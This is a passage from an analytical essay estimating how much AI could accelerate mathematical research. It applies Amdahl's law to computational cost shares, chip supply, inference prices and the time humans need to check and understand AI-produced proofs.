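Jones names pure mathematics as a field where cognition makes up nearly all the tasks, so a superintelligence could seemingly multiply progress enormously. In American research and development as a whole, by contrast, about a third of spending goes on things other than labour, including buildings and materials. But the limit on the gain in mathematics depends on how small f is. A share of 1% limits the gain to a factor of 100, and a share of 0.1% limits it to a factor of 1,000.

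A few famous computer proofs give a rough idea of how much computation's share of the cost varies. If an hour on one processor core costs two cents, the 80 processor-years for R(5,5) come to about $14,000. If the people involved did a year of work in total, at $10,000 a month, computation was about 10% of the total cost. The Pythagorean triples proof ran for two days on 800 cores, which would cost less than $800 at the same rate. For RSA-260, by contrast, the estimated $414,000 of GPU time was probably most of the cost.

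These estimates rest on assumed core-hour prices and labour costs, but they suggest that people can cost more than machines even in proofs known for their computation. These proofs are far more computational than most, so the average computational share across mathematics should be well below 10%, and only part of that share is computation that better ideas can't reduce.

The share could grow, however. As thinking takes less time, computation makes up a larger part of the time that remains, as in the 100-week project. AI agents also make large searches easier to write and run, so mathematicians may run more of them. That would raise the measured share without slowing anything down, as long as mathematicians could still work without the searches.

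### When the AI's own thinking is scarce

People also call a field compute-bound when there aren't enough chips to run the AI systems that do the thinking. This is a different limit from having problems that need a long calculation by any method. In Amdahl's law, long calculations determine f, the computational share, while a shortage of chips limits s, the speedup of everything else.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) measures AI labour as C × A, where C is the available computing power and A is how efficiently the AI uses it. If each theorem takes a fixed amount of AI labour, the number of theorems per year is proportional to C × A, even if f is zero. A company with enough chips for 100,000 agents could run only ten groups as large as the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

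This limit may be far above the current rate of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. If the same were true of mathematics, and the chips could do the work of two million top mathematicians, 1% of them could do the work of 20,000. This work would compete for chips with paying customers and AI research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research, so it is hard to tell how scarce this computing is now.

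Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold and the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10. If running a model became more efficient at the same rate, a fixed share of the chips would provide 10 to 33 times as much AI labour each year. But they warn that shortages of power or capital could slow the growth in chips.

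Falling inference prices relax the limit for anyone with a fixed budget. If the price of a given level of performance kept falling tenfold a year, a run that costs $6.5 million today would cost $650 in four years. Lower prices increase the total amount of research only if they come from more chips or more efficient models. If companies are just accepting lower profits, mathematicians can buy more tokens only by taking chips away from other users.

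Cheaper tokens don't shorten a long calculation, though, unless the AI uses them to find a better method.

### Human checking and understanding

The time people need to check and understand results can limit the speed of mathematics much more than computation does. Suppose that 1% of mathematical work is irreducible computation, 10% is people checking and understanding results, and AI does everything else 1,000 times faster. Mathematics as a whole would then move about 9 times faster. If AI could also do the human part 1,000 times faster, the whole would move about 91 times faster.

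Aaronson wrote on 7 October 2026 that OpenAI's release of the previous day contained 372 results, that Lean had certified some of them, and that people had understood almost none. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, asked GPT-6 Astra to state the main properties of one construction in the Unique Games proof, and the model had to combine claims from throughout the paper to answer. She also found that the citations were often irrelevant.

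If a specialist needed a month to understand each result, all 372 would take 31 years of work. Mathematicians could divide the work, but some of the subjects have only a few people who know them well enough, and another release could arrive before they finish. Preparing papers also takes human time. People worked with the model to turn its arguments for OpenAI's ten August results into manuscripts, according to the announcement Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

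The sites where mathematicians share their work are also under strain. arXiv, the main site for posting mathematics papers before peer review, limits each author to two new submissions a month. It also threatens a year's suspension for papers with unchecked AI output, such as invented references (CERN Courier, 2026). At two papers a month, one author would need more than 15 years to post 372 papers. The cap protects moderators' and readers' time, but it doesn't limit how many proofs an AI company can release, since the company can post them elsewhere. OpenAI put its October papers on the code-hosting site GitHub.

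How much human understanding limits acceleration depends on what counts as a result. Harris (2026) says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. If so, a theorem that nobody understands is unfinished, and mathematics can't accelerate more than people's learning does. AI can write better explanations and answer questions, but people still have to think the explanations through.

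People would also limit the number of theorems proved if they kept part of the research for themselves. Willison (2026) quotes an account of Terence Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up a problem. People would do the creative parts and AI most of the technical work. If the creative parts now take 20% of the time and don't get any faster, research as a whole can become at most five times as fast. This limit would come from a choice about how to organise research, so it would apply only where people keep to that choice.

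The human share may also shrink. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of AI research tasks that only people can do falls as AI improves. Under Amdahl's law, reducing the human share from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. Jones finds a similar pattern, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and that people start with two thirds of the research budget. If AI becomes infinitely productive but takes over only a quarter of people's tasks, progress is at most 4 times as fast. If it takes over 90% of those tasks, progress is at most 225 times as fast.

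AI systems can already build on a proof before humans understand it, if a computer can check the proof. OpenAI gave its agents the new Euler proof while they were working on Navier–Stokes, long before mathematicians could have absorbed it. Someone still has to make sure that a Lean file states the intended theorem, and the apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed that the checker can have bugs. But checking a statement and its definitions is usually far quicker than understanding the proof. Number theorists can now remove the generalized Riemann hypothesis from the assumptions of their theorems without reading 17 million lines of Lean.
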